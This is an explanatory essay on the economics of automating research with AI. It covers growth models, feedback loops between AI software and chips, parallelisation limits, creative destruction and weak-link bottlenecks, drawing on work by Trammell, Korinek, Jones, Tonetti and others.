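If AI could do everything that researchers do, an economy could buy research effort as it buys machines. Better technology would raise output, some of the extra output would pay for more AI researchers, and they would improve technology again. Whether this feedback makes growth accelerate depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. On the usual estimates for the American economy, automating research alone would raise growth without making it explode, but on the estimates for AI software and computer chips, it could explode. Both results assume that any number of researchers can usefully work at once and that someone will keep paying for them.

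### Capital in place of researchers

In the idea production function, Trammell and Korinek replace the human researchers, L, with capital, K, such as the computers that run automated research:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^λ

They assume at first that ordinary production still needs people. Output is then roughly proportional to A × L, because extra machines add little once every worker has enough of them. Capital grows in line with output, so K is proportional to A × L as well. Substituting this for K gives:

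g_A ∝ A^(λ−β) L^λ

Automating research changes the exponent on technology from −β to λ − β. Each advance still makes the next one harder to find, but it also makes more research possible. If λ equals β, these effects cancel, and technology can keep growing at a constant rate even if the population does not grow. If λ is greater than β, growth explodes, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

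Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.5 and technology starts out growing by 2% a year. It then doubles in 29 years, again in another 21 and a third time in another 15. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 100 years. Economists call the end of that period a singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something the formula leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

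The ratio λ/β determines whether growth explodes, but the difference λ − β determines how soon. If growth starts at 2%, with λ at 2 and β at 1, it reaches a singularity in 50 years. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.05, it takes 1,000 years, although the ratio is 2 in both cases. The timing is therefore hard to forecast, because we can estimate the ratio from past research much better than we can estimate either exponent.

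Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about one third for the American economy, far below the threshold of 1. At that ratio, automated research could not sustain steady growth with a constant population, let alone make growth explode. It would still raise long-run growth if the population were growing. With population growth at rate n, technology grows in the long run at λn/β with human researchers and at λn/(β − λ) with automated ones, so automation raises the growth rate from n/3 to n/2. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

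### A temporary burst

Before growth settled at its new rate, research effort could jump, because firms can build computers much faster than universities can train scientists. To show how large the jump might be, Trammell and Korinek use Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. If the software needed 100 times as much computation as a brain, the same chips could run only 100,000.

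The computing power of Nvidia's chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, 10 million virtual researchers would become 640 million in five years. Even if firms used only a small, fixed fraction of the chips for research, virtual researchers would soon outnumber human ones, and their number would keep doubling. If λ/β is one third, research effort that doubles every ten months pushes the growth rate of technology towards roughly 30% a year for as long as the doubling continues.

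A burst of growth from automated research could not continue indefinitely, because someone has to build and pay for the chips. Information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, so spending on it could outgrow the economy for some years. After that, the supply of chips could grow only as fast as chips improved and the economy expanded. But Trammell and Korinek point out that even a temporary burst might have permanent effects if it helped us sooner develop machines that can do all the work in ordinary production.

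### Adding automated production

The calculation so far assumes that extra machines cannot raise output without more workers or better technology. Trammell and Korinek relax this assumption by letting capital contribute to production directly. With a constant population:

Y ∝ A K^α

Here α is again the capital share. Capital still grows in line with output, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the formula for automated research gives:

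g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth explodes if λ/(1−α) is greater than β, or equivalently if α is greater than 1 − λ/β. If λ/β is one third, α must exceed two thirds. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for researchers' ability implies that λ/β is three fifths, so α would only have to exceed 0.4.

These thresholds require very different amounts of automation. If capital now earns a third of income and workers earn the rest, machines would have to take over work that earns about half of all labour income for α to reach two thirds, but only about a tenth for α to reach 0.4. Jones estimates that the American capital share was already 38.7% in 2012, in which case machines would have to take over even less.

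The two ratios also lead to very different growth rates when growth does not explode:

| | λ/β = 1/3 | λ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of technology with human researchers | n/3 | 3n/5 |
| With automated research, if extra machines alone cannot raise output | n/2 | 3n/2 |
| With automated research and α = 1/3 | 2n/3 | 6n |
| Growth explodes if α exceeds | 2/3 | 0.4 |

With population growth of 1% a year, the third row gives technology growth of 0.67% or 6% a year, depending on the ratio. An economy would take many decades to settle at either rate. But a modest disagreement about past research can still lead to very different predictions of growth under automated research, because the higher ratio brings the economy close to the threshold.

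The thresholds apply when machines can do all of research. If the exponent on capital in the research formula were only half of λ, α would have to exceed five sixths for the lower ratio and 0.7 for the higher one.

The formula also treats α as constant, which is correct only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one. If it is below one, α falls as machines accumulate and the number of workers stays fixed, so an explosion could begin and then die out. If machines could do all ordinary work, α would be 1 and would not fall. Scarce land and minerals might keep α slightly lower, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so α could still reach about 0.95, well above both thresholds.

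### Whether AI would face the same diminishing returns

The values of β and λ come from research done by people. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI researchers might face weaker diminishing returns.

A laboratory can copy its most capable model, so AI researchers need not become less able on average as their number grows, as human researchers do. This is the case for using a λ/β of three fifths instead of one third. But copies share the same blind spots. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the lack of variety among today's AI systems a severe limitation, but expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

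AI systems can also be made larger, whereas a bigger budget for human research only pays for more researchers, whose brains are no larger and who exchange information slowly by speaking and writing. If a large, closely connected AI system uses extra resources better than many separate researchers do, λ would be higher for AI.

A larger system might lower β as well. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl describe discovery as a search for useful combinations of existing ideas. On this view, ideas get harder to find partly because people cannot consider many ideas at once. An AI system that could consider larger combinations would run out of promising ones more slowly. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how much the exponents would change.

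We have the most data on the technologies that AI runs on. Research effort in computer chips grew only about a fifth as fast as the chips improved, which implies a λ/β of about 5. In software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the computation needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, so λ/β appears to be above 1. If automated research needed only chips and software, growth could easily explode.

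But these ratios credit all of the progress to researchers in the same industry. Chipmakers also used advances from other industries, and AI researchers had far more computing power for their experiments each year. Past progress also includes gains that firms cannot repeat. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Other kinds of software have improved by factors of thousands or more and may have much further to go.

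Research may also require information that only a working economy produces. For example, an AI researcher may need records of how nurses or mechanics handle unusual cases. If this information grows in proportion to output, adding more virtual researchers eventually stops helping. Technology would then advance only as fast as the economy supplied new information, and the threshold for an explosion would again depend on the ordinary λ/β instead of the higher ratios for chips and software.

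### Software and chips as feedback loops

Once AI can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which can improve the software again. AI can also design better chips and help factories make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements based on qualitative arguments.

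The software and chip feedback loops can accelerate progress together even if each would die out alone. Suppose that 10% more research effort eventually makes software about 6% better, and that research effort then rises by the same percentage as software improves. A 10% increase in effort leads to further increases of 6%, 3.6% and so on, until progress dies out. If chips respond in the same way, chip improvements alone would die out too. But when AI improves both, 10% more effort makes each 6% better, so effort rises by about 12%. The next increases are about 14% and 17%, so progress accelerates.

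Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector, such as software, can make research more productive in others, such as chips, which they call the technological feedback loop. In the economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

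The exact condition, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, is that growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix (a table of numbers) is above 1. Each number in the matrix is the percentage by which the yearly gain in one input, such as software quality or the number of chips, rises when another input is 1% larger. The largest eigenvalue is roughly the percentage by which the yearly gains rise when all the inputs are 1% larger. If it is 1.2, the gains rise faster than the inputs, so the percentage growth rate goes up. In Trammell and Korinek's first model, which has only one kind of technology, the eigenvalue is 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again that λ is greater than β.

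Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loop also works within a single AI company, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. This is already happening, and it could speed up AI progress long before AI has much effect on national output.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI fully automates software research and that automation in other sectors reaches only 5%. The simulated economy reached a singularity within six years.

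A little automation outside software can matter because the loops add up. If the software loop alone brought the economy almost to the threshold, even a weak loop elsewhere would push it past. Crossing the threshold therefore does not require AI that can run every laboratory or do most ordinary jobs.

Four assumptions matter most. AI must do all of software research, and the simulation takes this as given rather than predicting when it will happen. Returns to software research must stay high as software improves far beyond its present level, which past data cannot confirm. Tasks that still need people could slow progress, but Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Finally, as Trammell points out, models of this kind allow any number of researchers to work in parallel.

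Even if all of this holds, a true singularity may be out of reach. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent models inspired by economics make a singularity look too easy to reach, because they neglect how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next. If the first takes a year and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. That difference might hardly matter to people living through it, but it means that a forecast of a singularity within six years is better read as a forecast of very fast growth.

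Faster progress in AI research might also fail to spread to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output. An AI system can test a new algorithm quickly and cheaply, so it might become superhuman at this while remaining mediocre at work whose results are harder to check. Software progress could then accelerate sharply while measured economic growth barely changed. The gap between narrow and broad abilities might also close, for example if the narrow systems discovered how to learn new jobs from very few examples.

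### The strength of the software loop today

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the software loop was already strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026, meaning that AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the computing power used for training stayed the same.

Their calculation follows the loop through one cycle. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling effort eventually triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one scale. To complete the loop, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, which means each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

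Cunningham and colleagues estimated the gain per point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude models had made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Quadrupling productivity over 16 points means a gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% that the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower. But they think the gain per point has been rising.

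The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that it rises tenfold. If efficiency rose tenfold while research effort only tripled, each point would have to raise effort by only about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself on the 9% figure. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Better data from AI companies on both efficiency and research effort could resolve much of this uncertainty.

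### Limits to parallel research

The models above allow research to speed up without limit given enough researchers, which Trammell considers implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. Adding a second research team also achieves almost nothing if it repeats the first team's work, whereas a second factory can double a firm's output.

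Some economists have built growth theories around such a limit. Trammell and Korinek describe a version in which g_A ∝ f(L), where f rises with the number of researchers but never passes a fixed ceiling. This could explain why American growth stayed steady while the number of researchers multiplied. Extra researchers would have had little left to add, even though ideas were not getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimates do not rule this out, because they cannot show whether β and λ are both high or both very low. If the theory is right, automating research would bring growth only a little closer to its ceiling.

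The ceiling may rise as technology improves. In Trammell's own theory, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelisation technology", which includes anything that helps people or machines divide up research and combine the results. For the robot factory, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

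The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate but could not make it keep rising.

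AI research has limits of this kind as well. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each experiment shorter. Researchers also cannot avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store.

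A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. This should be easier for them than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could greatly increase the number that can usefully work together. But this would be a one-time increase, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach the new, higher limit.

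Nobody has measured these limits well. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

Until someone runs such experiments, past trends are more useful for ruling out an explosion than for predicting one. If software had improved more slowly than research effort grew, the software loop could not explode on a fixed supply of chips, with or without Trammell's limit. Software seems to have improved faster, but because that limit may apply, this is not enough to show that the loop would explode. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he considers its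 timing much less certain, which weakens the six-year figure in particular.

### Creative destruction

Even if researchers could speed up innovation without limit, firms might not want to pay for it. In Aghion and Howitt's theory of creative destruction, faster innovation leaves each new product less time to earn a profit.

Suppose a new design costs $10 million to develop and earns $5 million a year. The investment pays off if the design stays ahead of its rivals for more than two years. If AI sped up everyone's research so much that each design stayed ahead for only six months, it would earn $2.5 million and the firm would lose money. Firms would cut their research until innovation slowed enough for new designs to be profitable again.

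Trammell and Korinek note that many models in this tradition already treat capital as the only input to research. Research in these models is in effect fully automated, yet growth does not explode, because firms invest only as long as they expect to earn back their costs.

Automation could even slow growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones constructed an example in which innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. Firms that succeed in the other stage then lose their monopoly sooner, so firms invest less in that stage and innovation as a whole slows.

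However, AI should also make research cheaper. If the design in the example cost $2 million instead of $10 million, six months of profit would pay for it. Creative destruction therefore limits growth only if the time an innovation earns a profit shrinks faster than its cost. Governments can also pay for research without expecting a monopoly.

Automation might also help firms protect their discoveries. Human researchers can leave a company and use what they have learned to start a competitor, but Trammell presumes that AI researchers would not do this. Some growth models suggest that better protection of discoveries would speed up technological development tremendously.

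## Weak links in research and production

The growth argument's fifth premise is that no other input will hold progress back for long. Economists use "weak link" or "bottleneck" for an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the whole. If AI does half the work of a research project perfectly and for free, people and laboratories still have to do the other half. How much faster the project goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between AI's work and everything else. Most estimates put σ well below one. If they are right, weak links will slow any acceleration, and how long they do so depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

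### The most that one unlimited task can add

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made some of its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The quality of the other parts made no difference. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development.

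Most production is less fragile than a space shuttle, because more of one task partly makes up for a shortage of another. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and α₁ and α₂ are weights for how much each task matters. If σ is 1/2, ρ is −1 and output is a harmonic average of the tasks. Two equally important tasks, each in the amount of 1, then give an output of 1. If the amount of one task becomes infinite, output rises only to 2.

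Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this formula to work out the most that an unlimited supply of one task could add. Let s be the task's cost share, meaning its share of total spending. If firms pay each input its marginal product, s is also the task's share of the sum inside the brackets:

s = α₁Y₁^ρ / Y^ρ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so Y₁^ρ shrinks to zero as Y₁ grows without limit. The sum inside the brackets falls to 1 − s times its old value. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the change in output:

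new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 1/2, the exponent is −1 and unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The gain would be 0.9% if σ is 0.3 and 6% if σ is 0.75. If σ is one or more, the bound disappears and output becomes infinite.

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work without limit, assuming that such work earns half of all wages, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 19%. This calculation keeps the amount of every other task fixed, so the 19% is better read as the effect before anyone changes jobs. If the people whose work AI had taken over all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour in those jobs would double, and the same formula would give a gain of 48%, even without any new capital.

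### AI in a research budget

Laboratories can also move money from one task to another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks and asks how a laboratory should divide a fixed budget between people and machines. If AI makes half of the work free, the laboratory can buy twice as much of everything else. In general, spending the savings on the remaining tasks multiplies progress by a further 1/(1 − s), which raises the bound to (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

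The table shows how much faster research could go if AI did half or 90% of the work, measured by its present cost, in unlimited amounts:

| Share of research costs that AI makes free | σ | Speed-up if other inputs stay fixed | Speed-up if the savings buy more of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
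| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 90% | 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

The last column applies to a single laboratory, which can hire more technicians without raising their pay. If every laboratory tried to do this at once, technicians and equipment would become more expensive, so the effect on science as a whole would lie between the last two columns. The table shows immediate effects, which would fade as ideas got harder to find.

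In Benjamin Jones's model, three features determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He measures the strength of the bottlenecks with the parameter θ, which is the same as ρ above. In his main examples, θ is −1, so σ is 1/2.

About a third of R&D spending in rich countries goes on things other than staff. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks this money pays for, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But much of the money buys buildings, materials and equipment such as microscopes, which AI cannot replace. If AI could do only half of these tasks this well, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

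Taking over more of the researchers' own tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of what human researchers do, progress would be four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. With σ at 1/2, reaching that threshold requires machines to take over about half of human research tasks, however capable the machines are. Dario Amodei's millions of virtual geniuses would not reach it if more than half of those tasks had to happen outside a computer.

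The more tasks AI can do, the less productive it has to be at them to speed up progress by a given amount. If machines took over 60% of human tasks, they would have to become about 100 times as productive to make progress ten times as fast. If they took over 80%, they would have to become only about 10 times as productive.

Even a tenfold speed-up in some fields would not raise the economy's growth tenfold. People need housing, transport and medical care as well as software, so the fields that advance slowly would again limit overall growth. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. He adds that a much smaller acceleration would still matter enormously. Over 150 years, productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would multiply living standards by nearly 50 instead of about 15.

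### Experiments, trials, chips and physical work

*AI in Research & Development*, a talk by Benjamin Jones (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares research to opening doors along a corridor. AI can suggest which doors to try, but someone still has to find out what is behind them. For example, to turn one of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures into a cancer drug, researchers still have to find a compound that blocks the harmful process without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people.

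A slow step such as a clinical trial delays discoveries but does not always limit how many are made. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six years to test. If AI could design it in a day, it would reach patients after six years instead of ten. But a company with enough money and volunteers could test a hundred drugs at once, so after the first six years many more drugs might arrive each year. The six years matter more when researchers need the result of one trial to design the next. A shortage of volunteers would limit the number of new drugs however well AI designed them.

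Computing power is a weak link in AI research. Suppose chips account for half of an AI company's research costs and the company cannot get more of them. With σ at 1/2, an unlimited number of free AI researchers would only double its progress, and with σ at 0.3 they would raise it by about a third. The savings on salaries would not help, because there would be no extra chips to buy. This limit applies to the software feedback loop when the supply of chips is fixed.

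Physical work may remain a weak link for longer than work at a screen. Jones and Tonetti think that several decades from now, people will probably still rewire renovated buildings and help dementia patients who become confused at night. Laboratories need similar practical skills, such as repairing instruments and looking after animals. Some research also depends on permission. To use confidential US census data, an economist has to get the project approved, work in a secure data centre and have the results checked to ensure they reveal nothing about individuals.

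The weak links therefore differ between fields. Benjamin Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking, but might have only a modest effect on drug development or particle physics. AI's recent proofs of famous theorems fit this pattern. They show what AI can do in a field that needs no experiments, and are weaker evidence about fields that do.

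### What past automation contributed

Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries, so economic history offers some evidence about weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can use workers or machines for each task, and they automate it when machines become cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. TFP rises afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than workers.

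They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (growth of machine productivity − growth of worker productivity)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and other changes such as better products. For American private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1% a year and a gap of 3.6 percentage points between machines and workers. With an average capital share of 0.35, the gap adds about 1.3 points a year, which accounts for all of the 1.2% TFP growth. The gap was at least 3 points in every sector they studied, including farming, retail and car manufacturing.

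The estimated baseline is low partly because official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti also suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but had never used them for any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. As machines got better at the tasks they already did, those tasks would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of total spending, so further improvements would hardly have mattered. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast without any new uses, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge need not be true.

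A bigger problem is that Jones and Tonetti's automation figures come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, because official statistics do not record what share of tasks firms have automated. The tool listed 100 or more essential tasks for a sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

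If the true rate was half that, the minimum gap between machines and workers in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The historical finding depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti (2026) called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. Two months later, their estimate of the minimum gap across sectors had fallen from 5 points to 3, and their estimate of the share of TFP growth that depended on new automation from essentially all to 87%.

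### Simulations of future growth

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, firms automate more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They run the simulation with two rates of improvement:

| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
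| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

Incomes become infinite only if no essential task needs people forever. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. With the slower rate of improvement, the paths with and without such tasks look the same for about 75 years, so growth statistics would not show in that time whether any permanent weak links existed.

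In the slower simulation, with a baseline in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero, growth eventually approaches 19% a year. The formula for this rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year and Φ is the strength of the feedback loop, put at 0.95. A small error in Φ changes the result drastically. If Φ were 0.9, growth would approach 9%, and if it were one or more, growth would explode.

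The figures have changed since March. Charles Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show slightly faster growth if past patterns continue and much faster growth in the computer-industry simulation, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), describes a version of the paper in which that simulation reaches 13% growth by 2040, even though σ is 0.2 instead of 0.3.

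Charles Jones also wrote an essay, with the same title as his talk, for the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He notes that neither electricity nor the internet had a lasting effect on the growth rate of American income. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist reports one of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result if σ is 0.2 and nobody moves to other work.

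The blog concludes that AI's effect on growth will probably be modest for a decade or two. In the essay's abstract, however, Charles Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, though he expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that the dangers could arrive before the benefits. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system, and damage to one essential part of the economy can be very costly.

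### How long weak links might last

Davidson and colleagues found that low substitutability does not rule out explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the computer industry leads to the same conclusion over a longer period. The two papers differ mainly over how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation adds about x/(1 − σ) to annual growth if firms automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year and the capital share stays the same. At the historical rate of 1.7%, with σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 percentage points. To produce growth of 30% a year, firms would have to automate about 21% of the remaining tasks every year, roughly twelve times the historical rate. Explosive growth is therefore possible even with a low σ, but only if automation speeds up enormously.

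Bayesian Investor, a blogger, expects such a break, and predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, because factories can build more robots. The evidence is mainly the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but those tasks are mostly software work, and the blogger is extrapolating in predicting that robots will improve as quickly. The blogger also expects energy and similar limits to remain after 2030, and σ would still matter for those inputs because the formula applies to anything scarce.

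Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as a single stock that improves every task according to a fixed pattern. But companies would have a strong incentive to work on the weak links. When σ is below one, spending shifts towards whatever remains scarce, so an inventor who relieves the shortage earns more. If AI made drug design free, for instance, nearly all the money in drug development would go to testing, and faster testing methods would become very valuable. This incentive should lead companies to fix many weak links sooner, though some may persist despite the large reward for fixing them.

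Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from the past will hold for AI. AI could change how research effort turns into ideas by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. It could also make people more productive at the weak links themselves, for example by guiding an electrician through an unfamiliar building. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that either a machine or a person does each task. Coey admits that suggesting these effects is much easier than modeling them.

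Today's cost shares may mislead in either direction. Software's 2% of GDP reflects what people use software for at today's prices. If software were unlimited and free, it might take over work that now counts as management or design, which would make the relevant share much larger than 2%. But new tools can create new work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the important research tasks.

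Researchers can sometimes avoid a slow step altogether. AlphaFold, which also illustrates the limits of AI, lets biologists look up predicted structures that they would once have had to determine by experiment. In the model, this counts as automating another task, so it raises the share of work that AI does without changing σ. Researchers could also choose projects that need fewer experiments. That would speed up the fields where thinking is enough, but it would do little for a disease that scientists can understand only by studying patients.

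### How easily AI could replace other research inputs

The most direct evidence on σ in research comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who in 2019 estimated how researchers' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below one in every field, and about 1/2 in the typical field. But they compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different amounts of machinery. Two co-authors might be hard to substitute for each other for reasons that do not apply to an AI system and a microscope.

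Benjamin Jones supports the low figure for σ with historical examples. Statistical software now does in seconds calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Astronomers have telescopes that vastly exceed human sight and still do not understand dark matter. These examples suggest strong bottlenecks, but they cannot give a precise value for σ, because progress might have slowed without such tools and nobody knows how fast economics would have advanced with pen and paper.

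Jones and Tonetti base their economy-wide value of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of many such studies finds an average of 0.3, while two more recent studies find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute.

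The paper also examines how spending changed as computing became cheap. If σ were above one, computing's share of income would have risen, because people would have bought enough extra computing to outweigh the fall in price. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. This evidence is useful because it covers an enormous fall in price, whereas most estimates of σ come from much smaller changes. But AI might replace human work more readily than ordinary computing did.

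The elasticity between computing power and research labour matters most for AI research, and it is particularly hard to estimate because AI companies have increased both at once. Fast progress is then compatible with a high or low σ. But if σ is low, companies should spend a smaller share of their research budgets on computing power as it gets cheaper relative to researchers. A rising share would suggest that computing power can replace researchers, but it could also mean that AI had begun to do tasks that only people could do before.

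Experiments could separate these possibilities. Benjamin Jones proposes splitting a research problem into its component tasks, varying the effort spent on each and measuring how the final result changes. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Experimenters could give teams of AI agents the same AI research problem and independently vary the number of agents and the supply of chips. If extra agents stopped helping when chips were scarce, σ would be low for that kind of research, and the software feedback loop would be weaker than in models without this limit.

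## Automating research or automating ordinary work

AI that automated research would add a lot to growth, but AI that did ordinary jobs might add more. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, against the strong claim that AI's contribution to research will be worth more than everything else it does in the economy. Growth theory supports them on one important point, since machines that can replace workers in production could speed up growth without doing any research. But by their figures, AI workers are worth more in research while they are scarce, and faster research could bring machines that replace workers much sooner.

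### The case against the strong claim

Erdil and Barnett argue that whoever wants to create the most value should automate what the economy now pays the most for, which is ordinary labour. In the United States, 1% more labour of all kinds raises output by about 0.6%, while they think 1% more R&D probably raises it by about 0.12%. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

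Companies also have a stronger incentive to automate ordinary work than research. A company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit, because other firms learn from it. If the same company uses AI to do its accounts, it keeps the savings until its competitors do the same. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI systems to earn most of their revenue outside R&D.

They still expect technical progress to speed up. A much larger economy could invest more, and firms would learn by doing as they produced more, so growth might reach ten times its present rate or more even if laboratories contributed little. Even if AI took over research completely, they would expect it to advance science mainly through other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. Their claim is therefore partly a matter of definition, since a robot that builds a telescope counts as ordinary labour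 even though astronomers need the telescope to make their discoveries.

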